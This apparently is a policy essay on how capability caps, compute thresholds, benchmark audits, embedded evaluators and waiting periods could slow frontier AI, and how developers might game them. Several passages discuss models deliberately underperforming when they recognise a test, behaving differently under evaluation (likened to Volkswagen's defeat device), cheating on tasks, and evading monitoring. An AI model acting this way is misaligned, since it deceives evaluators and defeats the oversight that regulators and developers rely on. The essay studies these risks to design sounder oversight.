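His argument that a cap would lead to more dangerous training relies much more on Anthropic's private audits and experience, so readers have better reason to consider what Anthropic would gain if they believed it. They have similar reason to consider OpenAI's interest in Pachocki's argument. Anyone can see the advantage of a metric that is available before reinforcement learning begins, but only OpenAI can check what its models achieved on its internal mathematics evaluation. The public figures don't establish which metric is better either. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) notes that researchers haven't agreed on why OpenAI's loss began to fall so much faster without an equivalent acceleration in capability scores.

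### The compute threshold in two state laws

Legislators have already written one metric, training compute, into law. California's SB 53 and the RAISE Act place extra safety duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The California law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. The metric is practical because a developer can estimate it before training starts and nobody has to agree on a test.

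Even so, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below the threshold, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed on 4 December. backslashN reports a clarification that this figure includes training after pretraining, so California's broader way of counting wouldn't put those models above the threshold.

Anthropic has asked since June for the threshold to be lowered to 10²⁵ FLOPs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on McCandlish's statement. A company that wanted as little regulation as possible would defend the 10²⁶ threshold and keep quiet about having trained most of its models this year with less compute than that. McCandlish said Anthropic had described 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported SB 53. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers because the company believes it trains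 more efficiently, though it can't see its rivals' figures.

Other explanations are less flattering. Nesov points out that "most" models could exclude Fable and Mythos, the strongest ones. Under SB 53, a company counts as a frontier developer once it has trained a single model over the threshold, so Anthropic may already have many of the duties that a lower threshold would bring. If so, lowering the threshold would burden Anthropic less than it sounds. News that Anthropic can build frontier models cheaply could also impress investors in its share offering, even if, as McCandlish says, publishing the information hurts Anthropic competitively.

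Anthropic's request for a tighter law counts against the simple story that a company lobbies for whichever threshold leaves out its own models, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic's motives are pure. Stigler would have looked for a barrier to entry, since established firms can often afford rules that new firms can't. That explanation is weaker here because the proposal concerns large developers. Wanting good publicity doesn't explain the request very well either, because Anthropic could have advertised its efficiency without asking for a tighter law, and it had been asking for six months before it revealed how little computing power its models used.

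Whatever its motives, Anthropic is right that a compute threshold goes out of date. In the example in its safety policy, algorithmic efficiency triples in an ordinary year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train now would take only 10²⁵ in about 25 months, so a threshold of 10²⁵ would then be as lax as 10²⁶ is today. If efficiency improved at double the rate, this would take about half as long. McCandlish wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a training run. backslashN is more pessimistic, noting that many proposed international agreements would monitor large computing clusters and would work less well if smaller clusters were enough to train a dangerous model.

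Statutes also tend to take longer to change than export rules, which officials can rewrite themselves. SB 53 partly addresses this delay by having California's Department of Technology recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027. The legislature set that schedule before anyone outside the companies knew which models had fallen below the threshold.

### Who pays for a benchmark

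FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is one of the tests that feed into the ECI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the benchmark's 300 core problems. OpenAI also has the solutions, except for 50 problems for which Epoch AI planned to give it only the questions. Epoch AI may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems or answers with anyone else.

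Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, and OpenAI agreed only shortly before it unveiled its o3 model in December. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI then promoted o3's score of 25.2%, against a previous best of 2.0%. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems didn't know who was paying. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post that publicised the complaint, describes a general impression that the questions would stay private and only Epoch AI would run the test. Epoch AI admitted that it should have communicated more clearly and promised to tell contributors to future projects about funding and data access before they took part.

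None of this shows that o3's score was inflated. Under a ceiling, the ownership terms would matter more than access to the answers. A developer doesn't need the answers to score low, but an adjudicator who wanted to inspect the problems would need permission from OpenAI, one of the companies it was judging.

A funder also influences which abilities have a good test. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and its GPT-6 Astra later led on mathematics. A strong result is good publicity, but under a relative cap it would also raise OpenAI's index score and might force it to wait. A developer expecting such a cap would do better to fund tests of whatever its rival does best. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath when no cap was in prospect, so the case shows how much control a funder can have, but not how a developer would use it to avoid restraint.

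### Who retires a benchmark

In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems it had selected from an older benchmark with the help of software engineers. Each problem gives a model a real bug report and the code it refers to, and hidden tests check the model's fix. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

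The benchmark's tests rejected some correct answers. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. Some tests required a function with a particular name that the bug report never mentioned, so a working fix that used another name would fail. A perfect coder who failed all the flawed problems would score 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

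OpenAI's other reason was contamination. It had GPT-5 question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the problems, and found that each could reproduce parts of the original solutions or problem descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve without inside knowledge.

The decision was also convenient for OpenAI. Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at 80.9%, narrowly ahead of GPT-5.2, and OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, on which it had recently advertised a record of its own. But OpenAI published enough detail for others to examine its reasons, and some of it reflected poorly on its own model. Epoch AI reached a milder verdict. Its page for the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, now labels it "Flawed" but still lists results, and mentions an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the problems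 had errors.

OpenAI later also audited SWE-bench Pro, the replacement it had recommended. The best score on the public part of the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks in that part are broken. A process that relied partly on AI agents counted 200 broken tasks, and human engineers counted 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, which makes it less likely that it chose SWE-bench Pro simply to look good. However, OpenAI doesn't name the model that scored 80.3%, so it is unclear which company held the top score.

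A developer under an absolute cap on benchmark scores may prefer to keep a broken benchmark. Suppose a model solves 400 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, or 80%, and fails all 82 flawed ones. If the adjudicator removes the flawed problems, the model's score rises to 400 out of 418, or 95.7%. Under a cap of 85%, the developer would go from compliance to breach without any change to the model, so it would have an incentive to defend the old test as an established standard. Proposals to keep a benchmark therefore need as much scrutiny as proposals to drop one.

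### Telling a necessary update from a convenient one

Most benchmarks have flaws, which makes it hard to judge a developer's motives for challenging one. For example, an index might contain ten tests, each with enough broken questions to justify removing it. A developer could publish accurate audits of only the three tests that put its lead over the limit, and so get the index it wanted. Checking the quality of its evidence wouldn't expose this, because the bias lies in which tests it chose to examine.

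Rules fixed in advance would help most with that problem. For example, the parties could agree to audit every benchmark in the index once a year and remove any in which more than 10% of the questions are broken. On OpenAI's figures, this rule would remove both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, whichever developer was ahead. It would keep MMLU, which has errors in about 6.5% of its questions, even though MMLU can no longer separate the leading models. The parties would therefore need another rule for saturated benchmarks, and probably some way to deal with unforeseen problems, such as allowing exceptions but requiring more evidence for them.

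A custodian independent of the developers should hold the questions and conduct the audits. FrontierMath's holdout set only partly meets this standard, since OpenAI doesn't get the answers but still owns the problems. If all the developers paid the custodian through a common fund, none could punish it by withdrawing a contract. The custodian would also need access to internal models. According to 机器之心, OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to embedded evaluators, who could run the tests inside the companies.

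The custodian should give dated reasons for each change and estimate its effect on scores. Epoch AI does much of this for SWE-bench Verified, logging each new version, what changed and whether it expects scores to move. It leaves out 16 of the 500 problems because they don't run reliably on its systems, and it calculates that this could shift a score by at most 3.2 percentage points. Leaving them out of another set of results for GPT-5 Mini changed the score by 0.1 points. An adjudicator with figures like these could tell whether a technical correction was large enough to change which developer had to wait.

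For a bigger change, the custodian could run the old and new versions side by side for a few months and publish both sets of results. Statistical agencies do something similar when they replace the basket of goods in a price index. When Epoch AI substantially upgraded its setup for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it re-ran key models, and their scores improved significantly. Without those repeat tests, a reader could have attributed gains from the new setup to better models. In the example with two labs, running both versions would show that adding three coding benchmarks moved the duty to hold back from Lab B to Lab A. It wouldn't show whether the additions were justified, but Lab B could no longer present them as a minor correction.

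A delay before the new version takes effect would also make lobbying harder. The lead on Epoch AI's index typically lasts only weeks, so a developer arguing over a change that starts in six months can't be sure who will be ahead by then. A delay works less well against lobbying over the balance between fields, because a lab that is strong in coding today will probably still be strong in coding six months later. It also leaves a faulty test in force until the new version starts. Under an absolute cap, the parties could apply corrections that tighten the limit at once and delay those that loosen it. This wouldn't work under a relative cap, because a change that frees one developer to release its model may oblige another to hold back.

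## Whether a published metric can bind without being gamed

An independent custodian can stop developers from choosing the tests, but not from aiming at the limit. That isn't an objection in itself, because everyone under a binding limit aims at it. A driver may count drinks to stay just below the legal blood-alcohol limit, but the law still works because the easiest way to stay below it is to drink less. By contrast, the Bank of England's corset failed because guaranteeing a bill was cheaper for a bank than lending less.

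A capability limit can be a target and still be a good rule, but it fails if a developer has an easier way to satisfy it than the restraint its drafters wanted. People have suggested several ways to make restraint the easiest option. No developer has yet worked under a benchmark cap that used any of them, so most of the evidence comes from economic theory and other industries.

### Metrics that are expensive to lower

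The drafters could pick a metric that a developer would hate to see fall. Kaplan's argument for composite scores over loss relies on this reluctance, though it works much better for products than for internal models. The metric also doesn't have to be a test score. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), a response from the AI Futures Project, favours a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. A developer can quickly spoil a test result, but it can't do much research without chips, which leave a record in invoices and electricity bills. It would still have a reason to record capability experiments as safety research or as work for customers.

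Anthropic has published three measures of its own operations: how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The first would be hard to lower honestly, because people would have to take back work that AI now does. It could be easy to lower on paper, because someone has to decide whether code that a model wrote and an engineer approved after a glance counts as the model's work or the engineer's.

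### Any one limit, or all of them

Kaplan's bundle of four measures could make gaming harder, but only if the rule for combining them is right. Suppose a model is over all four limits, and hiding this would take the developer 5 units of effort for loss, 30 for research speed-up, 40 for the ability to evade monitoring and 60 for a composite index. Suppose also that each measure has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a model that is under its limit, and that these errors are independent.

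| Developer must stop if the model exceeds | Measures it has to game | Cost of gaming | Chance of wrongly stopping a compliant model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any one limit | All four | 135 | 18.5% |
| Any two | The cheapest three | 75 | 1.4% |
| Any three | The cheapest two | 35 | 0.05% |
| All four | The cheapest one | 5 | Under 0.001% |

If all four limits must be triggered, a developer can avoid restraint by gaming only the easiest measure, and the other three add nothing. If any one limit is enough, the developer has to game all four, but nearly one in five compliant models gets stopped by mistake. After a few such mistakes, developers would have a good argument for dropping whichever measure caused them.

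In the earlier example, a developer lost 100 by holding back, and gaming carried an expected penalty of 30 on top of its direct cost. With those figures, gaming costs 105 under the two-limit rule, so the developer holds back, as it would under the one-limit rule. The two-limit rule produces about a thirteenth as many false alarms as the one-limit rule.

The real advantage of combining measures would probably be smaller, because measures that share benchmarks share errors. One trick may also defeat several measures, since a model that underperforms whenever it recognises a test would do badly on both the index and the monitoring tests. The drafters would do better to combine measures that have little in common, such as a test score, a computing budget and a record of how staff use the model.

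### Keeping the tests secret

Secret questions don't stop a model from giving wrong answers on purpose. But if a developer doesn't know which abilities an adjudicator will test, it can't as easily shift its effort to the untested ones.

In 2006 the economist Edward Lazear compared high-stakes school tests to police patrols. Suppose the police can watch only 10 of a city's 100 miles of road. If they announce which 10, drivers slow down there and speed on the other 90. If they don't, every mile carries a 10% risk of a fine, and drivers obey the limit either everywhere or nowhere. Secrecy works if

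$$sF > B$$

where *s* is the share of road the police watch, *F* is the fine and *B* is what a driver gains by speeding on one mile.

An adjudicator who has time to test only 10 of 100 abilities faces the same choice. Suppose the developer gains 1 from exceeding the limit on any one ability.

| Penalty for each breach found | If the adjudicator announces the 10 | If it keeps them secret |
| --- | --- | --- |
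| 5 | Restraint on 10 abilities | Restraint on none, since the expected penalty is 0.5 |
| 20 | Restraint on 10 abilities | Restraint on all 100, since the expected penalty is 2 |

Lazear similarly concluded that schools should announce what they will test if pupils find learning hard, and otherwise keep it secret. Breaking a voluntary AI commitment mostly damages a developer's reputation, and that penalty may well be too light for secrecy to work. An adjudicator might then get restraint on ten abilities by announcing them, but on none by keeping a hundred secret.

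A milder option is to publish the tests but hide how much each will count. Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer analysed such schemes in 2018, in a model where a worker has two tasks and privately knows which is easier. Uncertainty about the weights leads the worker to balance the two tasks, but also exposes the worker to more risk.

Suppose the cap is 70 and the score is a weighted average of coding and science. If a developer knows that coding counts for 40% and its model scores 60 in science, the model can score up to 85 in coding. If the adjudicator will instead choose a coding weight of 40% or 60% at random after training, the developer has to keep coding below about 77 to be sure of staying under the cap. This restricts the developer, but few companies would sign an agreement under which they could spend heavily on a model and then lose the right to sell it because of a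 random draw. The scheme also works best when the party being measured has only a weak preference between the tasks. A developer that badly wants coding ability, because it speeds up the company's own research, might prefer to risk exceeding the cap.

Keeping the questions secret also removes much of a score's appeal, because outsiders can't recompute the result without them. The custodian could publish each set after use, as exam boards do, but writing a new set of very hard problems every few months is expensive. And if the test runs on an internal model inside the company's own systems, the company's engineers may be able to read the questions.

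Volkswagen evaded an emissions cap by programming its diesel cars to turn their pollution controls fully on only during the official test. American regulators ran the test in a laboratory using a published driving pattern, and the software detected it from cues such as the position of the steering wheel. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University drove two of the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments and measured nitrogen oxides at up to 35 times the legal limit. European regulators later added a road test.

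A developer could train a model to behave differently when it detects a test, as some diesel cars were programmed to do during emissions tests. Fable 5.2 already cheats much less when its prompt describes a task as part of a benchmark, though there is no evidence that Anthropic intended this. The equivalent of a road test would be to score a sample of the work that staff gave the model the previous week, which only someone inside the company could do.

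### Evaluators inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower progress and asked companies to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic committed to admitting them without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI on 12 September.

Anthropic's arrangement is further along. Six METR employees have worked there since October, using company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes their terms. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories it set beforehand, including customer data, legally privileged material and model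 architecture details. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. This matters because redactions can remove most of the useful evidence, as they did from METR's October assessment.

Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

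| Assessor | Task | Length, where published |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models might covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | Analysis of what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | |

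In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to let them in at all, but agreed that OpenAI hadn't kept Altman's promise.

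One of Apollo's terms makes under-reporting harder to detect. Some of the best evidence about an internal model's ability is what researchers say about working with it, but Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, so readers would at least learn that something was missing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain its limits as an essential part of the deal.

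OpenAI's four assessors work on alignment and safeguards, and none has the job of certifying how capable its best internal model is. Anthropic wants its evaluators to monitor its three measures of research, oversight and computing power, which is closer to what an adjudicator needs. Neither company has asked anyone to run the same capability tests on internal models at both, so a relative cap that covered internal models would need a new mandate. It would also need evaluators who stay for as long as the cap lasts, because a developer could wait out a six-week visit.

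Evaluators' independence is another problem. Anthropic thinks evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there is no settled system for funding the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years, and Accenture also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI. Mowshowitz repeats a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined the offer.

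Anthropic compares its evaluators to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. Unlike those examiners, who have legal authority, AI evaluators are present by agreement and can lose their access. But legal authority doesn't guarantee independence. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its supervision, and his 2009 report described examiners who had become too deferential to the banks. Amodei now wants a law requiring all frontier companies to admit embedded evaluators. Such a law would address the threat of losing access, but it wouldn't address deference.

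### Relying on the score less than it seems to deserve

An adjudicator with inside evidence has to decide how much weight to give the score. The economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik argued in 2022 that if people manipulate data more when more depends on it, a decision-maker should commit to giving the data less weight than its accuracy would justify.

Imagine an adjudicator who decides how long each developer should wait before its next release. The right wait varies between developers, with a standard deviation of one month, and scores would reveal it exactly if nobody gamed them. Let *w* be the weight on the score, from 0 (ignore it) to 1 (rely on it fully). Developers lower their scores in proportion to *w*, and some are better at it than others. The adjudicator can correct for the average amount of gaming, but not for these differences. With gaming ability scaled to have the same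 spread as the right wait, the average squared error is

$$(1-w)^2 + w^4$$

The first term is the cost of ignoring information, and the second is the error that gaming adds.

| Weight on the score | Average squared error |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

Relying fully on the score works as badly as ignoring it. An adjudicator who treated the current amount of gaming as fixed, and chose the best weight for scores of that quality, would settle on a weight of 0.68. Lowering the weight to 0.59 wastes a little information but reduces gaming enough to cut the error by about 9%.

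The adjudicator gets this small gain only by fixing the weight it gives scores in advance and sticking to it. Once fairly honest scores are in, it would do better that time by giving them more weight, but developers who expect this will game more from the start.

The argument applies more strongly to a hard cap, under which a tenth of a point can determine whether a company may sell its best model. A developer will spend a lot to shift its score by that much. If each point of lead instead added a week to the wait, a tenth of a point would change the wait by less than a day.

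### A score that starts a review

Less would also depend on the score if it only triggered an investigation. An adjudicator would then decide whether the developer had broken its commitment, using the score along with computing budgets, staff interviews and samples of the model's work.

In the United States, companies planning a merger above a certain size must notify the authorities and usually wait 30 days before completing it, which gives officials time to review it. Size alone doesn't make the merger illegal, but companies still game the threshold. Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma studied drug companies that bought a rival's project in order to shut it down, and found in 2021 that these purchases disproportionately fell just below the size at which notification was required. American officials can still challenge a merger below that size. Whoever adjudicates AI restraint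 commitments would need the same power to review cases below the threshold. Otherwise, developers would aim just below the review threshold instead of just below the cap.

Setting the trigger low would help too. Judging by the intervals for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, a model has to score about 4.3 points below its rival before anyone can be 95% sure it is weaker. If every model inside that margin went to review, Fable 5 and Opus 5 would both have been reviewed, with no argument over whether 0.12 points below was enough. But nearly every flagship from a company near the frontier would be reviewed too, so the drafters might as well require a review of every flagship and not calculate the margin.

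The commitment also has to specify whether the developer may release the model during the review. The review can do little about a model that is already out. If the developer must wait, the adjudicator can block a model by doing nothing, so a deadline is important. At the recent pace, a month's wait sets a developer back by a bit over one ECI point of progress, which is probably tolerable.

The serious objection to a review triggered by a score is that an adjudicator still has to judge whether a lead is "significant", which the score was supposed to make unnecessary. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models through a well-defined process that avoids secretive decisions. Lifland supports that power but thinks contested judgments are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. A review does have one advantage over Anthropic's lead clause, under which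 Anthropic judges its own lead, because somebody else would judge the lead and would have to start the review once the score triggered it.

### Changing the rule when someone games it

Larsen and colleagues hope to amend a limit on loss as developers find ways to game it, but it is hard to tell whether some of the cases they list are gaming. A company might start training its models to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in gaps instead of predicting the next token. It might adopt an unusual way of splitting text into tokens. Any of these changes could make the measured loss worse, even if the company made it in an honest attempt to train a better model.

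The rules for a metric also have to be amended as quickly as developers find ways to game it. Nvidia had a compliant chip for China about a month after the US export rules of October 2022, and the government took another eleven months to respond. A voluntary agreement, which can't change without its members' consent, could easily be slower. At 14 points a year, the frontier would rise by nearly 13 points during an eleven-month delay.

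Tax authorities have the same problem, and some can act before the rules are next amended. Since 2013, British law has let officials cancel the benefit of an "abusive" tax scheme even if it complies with every specific rule. The law applies only if nobody could reasonably regard the scheme as a reasonable course of action, and officials must first consult an independent panel. A similar clause in a restraint commitment would catch the model that never uses the letter Z. It would not catch multi-token prediction, which developers have a good engineering reason to use. The high standard protects honest developers, but it also lets subtler gaming through until somebody amends the rule.

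### Limits on time

Time limits are much harder to fake than benchmark results, so they seem to offer a way to avoid gaming. In November, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a new frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future ones. An agency could extend the period. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes a shorter version that Anthropic is trying now. For 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic won't apply it to research on making future models more capable. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026).

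Two groups have estimated how much time these measures would gain. The waiting periods in the table apply to every new model.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months (for 60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

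The first two columns are Lifland's medians. The last comes from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), which used the AI Futures Project's own model, so the two estimates aren't independent. Lifland also modelled the six-week pretraining delay and found that it pushed back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

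The delays are short because researchers keep working during a wait, using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. At 14 points a year, a 14-day wait means working with a model about half a point weaker, and a 60-day wait means about 2.3 points. The effect accumulates over successive models, so a 60-day wait can delay superintelligence by more than 60 days. Häggström supposed six more generations of models and no progress during each wait, which gives 6 × 14 = 84 days. Gould and Bostock's figure is less than half that. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals wouldn't delay superintelligence that long.

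The six-week delay gains even less because it applies only once, to a single pretraining run, and research continues throughout. It is a bigger commercial sacrifice, though, because the median stay at the top of Epoch AI's index is about seven weeks, and a six-week delay can take up most of a company's time in the lead. A measure can therefore be expensive for a developer, and good evidence that the developer is sincere, while barely affecting when dangerous AI arrives.

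A waiting period becomes a tighter limit as research speeds up, which is when people would want one. If AI doubles the pace of research, each day of waiting holds back twice as much progress.

### When is a model new, and when is it finished?

The waiting period is easy to check, but the rule also has to specify which models start it, and when. Anthropic's version applies to a model that "advances the frontier", so it again depends on a benchmark lead. If the frontier means the best model at any company, a developer in second place never has to wait, even if its new model is far better than its old one. If it means the best model at that company, someone still has to measure the improvement.

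Amodei's legal version needs a definition of "significantly greater". If it meant five points on AECI, neither Fable 5.1, which gained 4.7 points over Fable 5, nor Fable 5.2, which gained another 4.8, would have had to wait, although together they gained 9.5. A developer could divide any large advance into steps like these. In his estimate for the 60-to-90-day wait, Lifland explicitly makes the generous assumption that every incremental improvement counts, so dividing advances this way would remove much of the modelled benefit. The drafters could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a full wait, instead of with the model immediately before it.

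"After training" is also vague. A model goes through pretraining and then months of reinforcement learning, and developers save usable copies throughout. Anthropic's wording covers the 14 days after training but doesn't mention research with an unfinished copy before then. A developer could also declare a model finished early and keep improving it during the 14 days, calling the changes an "update". If a developer already tests each model for ten days before staff may use it, a 14-day wait that began at the same time would add only four days.

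Anthropic also exempts safety and security work. This is sensible, since a better model may find flaws that a weaker one missed. But some safety work also improves capabilities. Using a model to repair faulty training environments makes the next model less likely to cheat, and probably more capable. The promise covers research "aimed at" improving capabilities, so compliance depends on what the researchers intended.

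The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would start the waiting period only when the company releases the model to the public. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) summarises his argument that using a powerful model to build its successor is riskier than releasing it, so a company that can't safely release a model certainly shouldn't use it to build the next one. This would replace an obscure internal date with a public one, and outsiders could test the model during the wait.

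Patel's rule would also be much stricter than it sounds. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, so under the rule it couldn't use any new one for capabilities research until then. A company might respond by rushing its safeguards. It might also release a restricted version of a model, just as Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with more safeguards, and argue that the clock had started for both.

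A delay to pretraining is hard to verify because only the company knows when it would otherwise have started. It could announce a six-week delay to a run that was going to be six weeks late anyway. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, and embedded evaluators could check by reading planning documents from before the announcement. They could also check computer logs to see which models researchers used during a 14-day wait. Checking a log is much easier than measuring a model's ability, which is the best reason to prefer time limits despite their vague wording.

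### The case for a metric that developers can game

The alternative to a gameable metric may be no limit at all, or a promise as vague as "not meaningfully". Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that somebody will probably try to slow AI down soon, whether or not the details are ready. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), he warns that unless people develop workable mechanisms now, policymakers will turn to a flawed one later. A metric with known faults would at least give policymakers something to improve.

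Partial compliance still slows progress. Ivanov estimated that a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of progress. Suppose full compliance would cut the frontier's annual gain from 14 points to 7, but gaming recovered 5 of the lost points. The frontier would gain 12 points, ending the year about seven weeks behind where it would have been without the cap. Gaming also takes time to set up, so a cap may work best in its first months, as the Bank of England concluded about temporary ceilings on deposits. A short cap during a dangerous period could be worth having even if everyone expected developers to get around it eventually.

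Published figures are also useful before anyone agrees on a limit. Mowshowitz thinks it is fine if companies' losses can't be compared at first, because the change in loss across one company's models matters most. Each developer could then have a limit on its own scale, and companies wouldn't have to agree on whose text or tokens to use. He also quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. That makes it hard to choose the right limit, but people could still notice if loss began to fall faster. Practice has some value too, which is partly why Lifland likes Anthropic's 14-day trial. It lets the company rehearse a technique that it may later need to use for longer.

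This assumes that people don't trust the metric too much. If a government drops other measures because scores are low, the gamed metric is worse than no metric. The cap could also push developers into more dangerous kinds of training, as Kaplan fears.

The first danger has a fairly simple remedy, because under a cap a high score is still good evidence of ability, even though a low one isn't. The adjudicator should therefore treat a score well over the limit as grounds to stop a developer, but never excuse a developer from inspection because it scored low.
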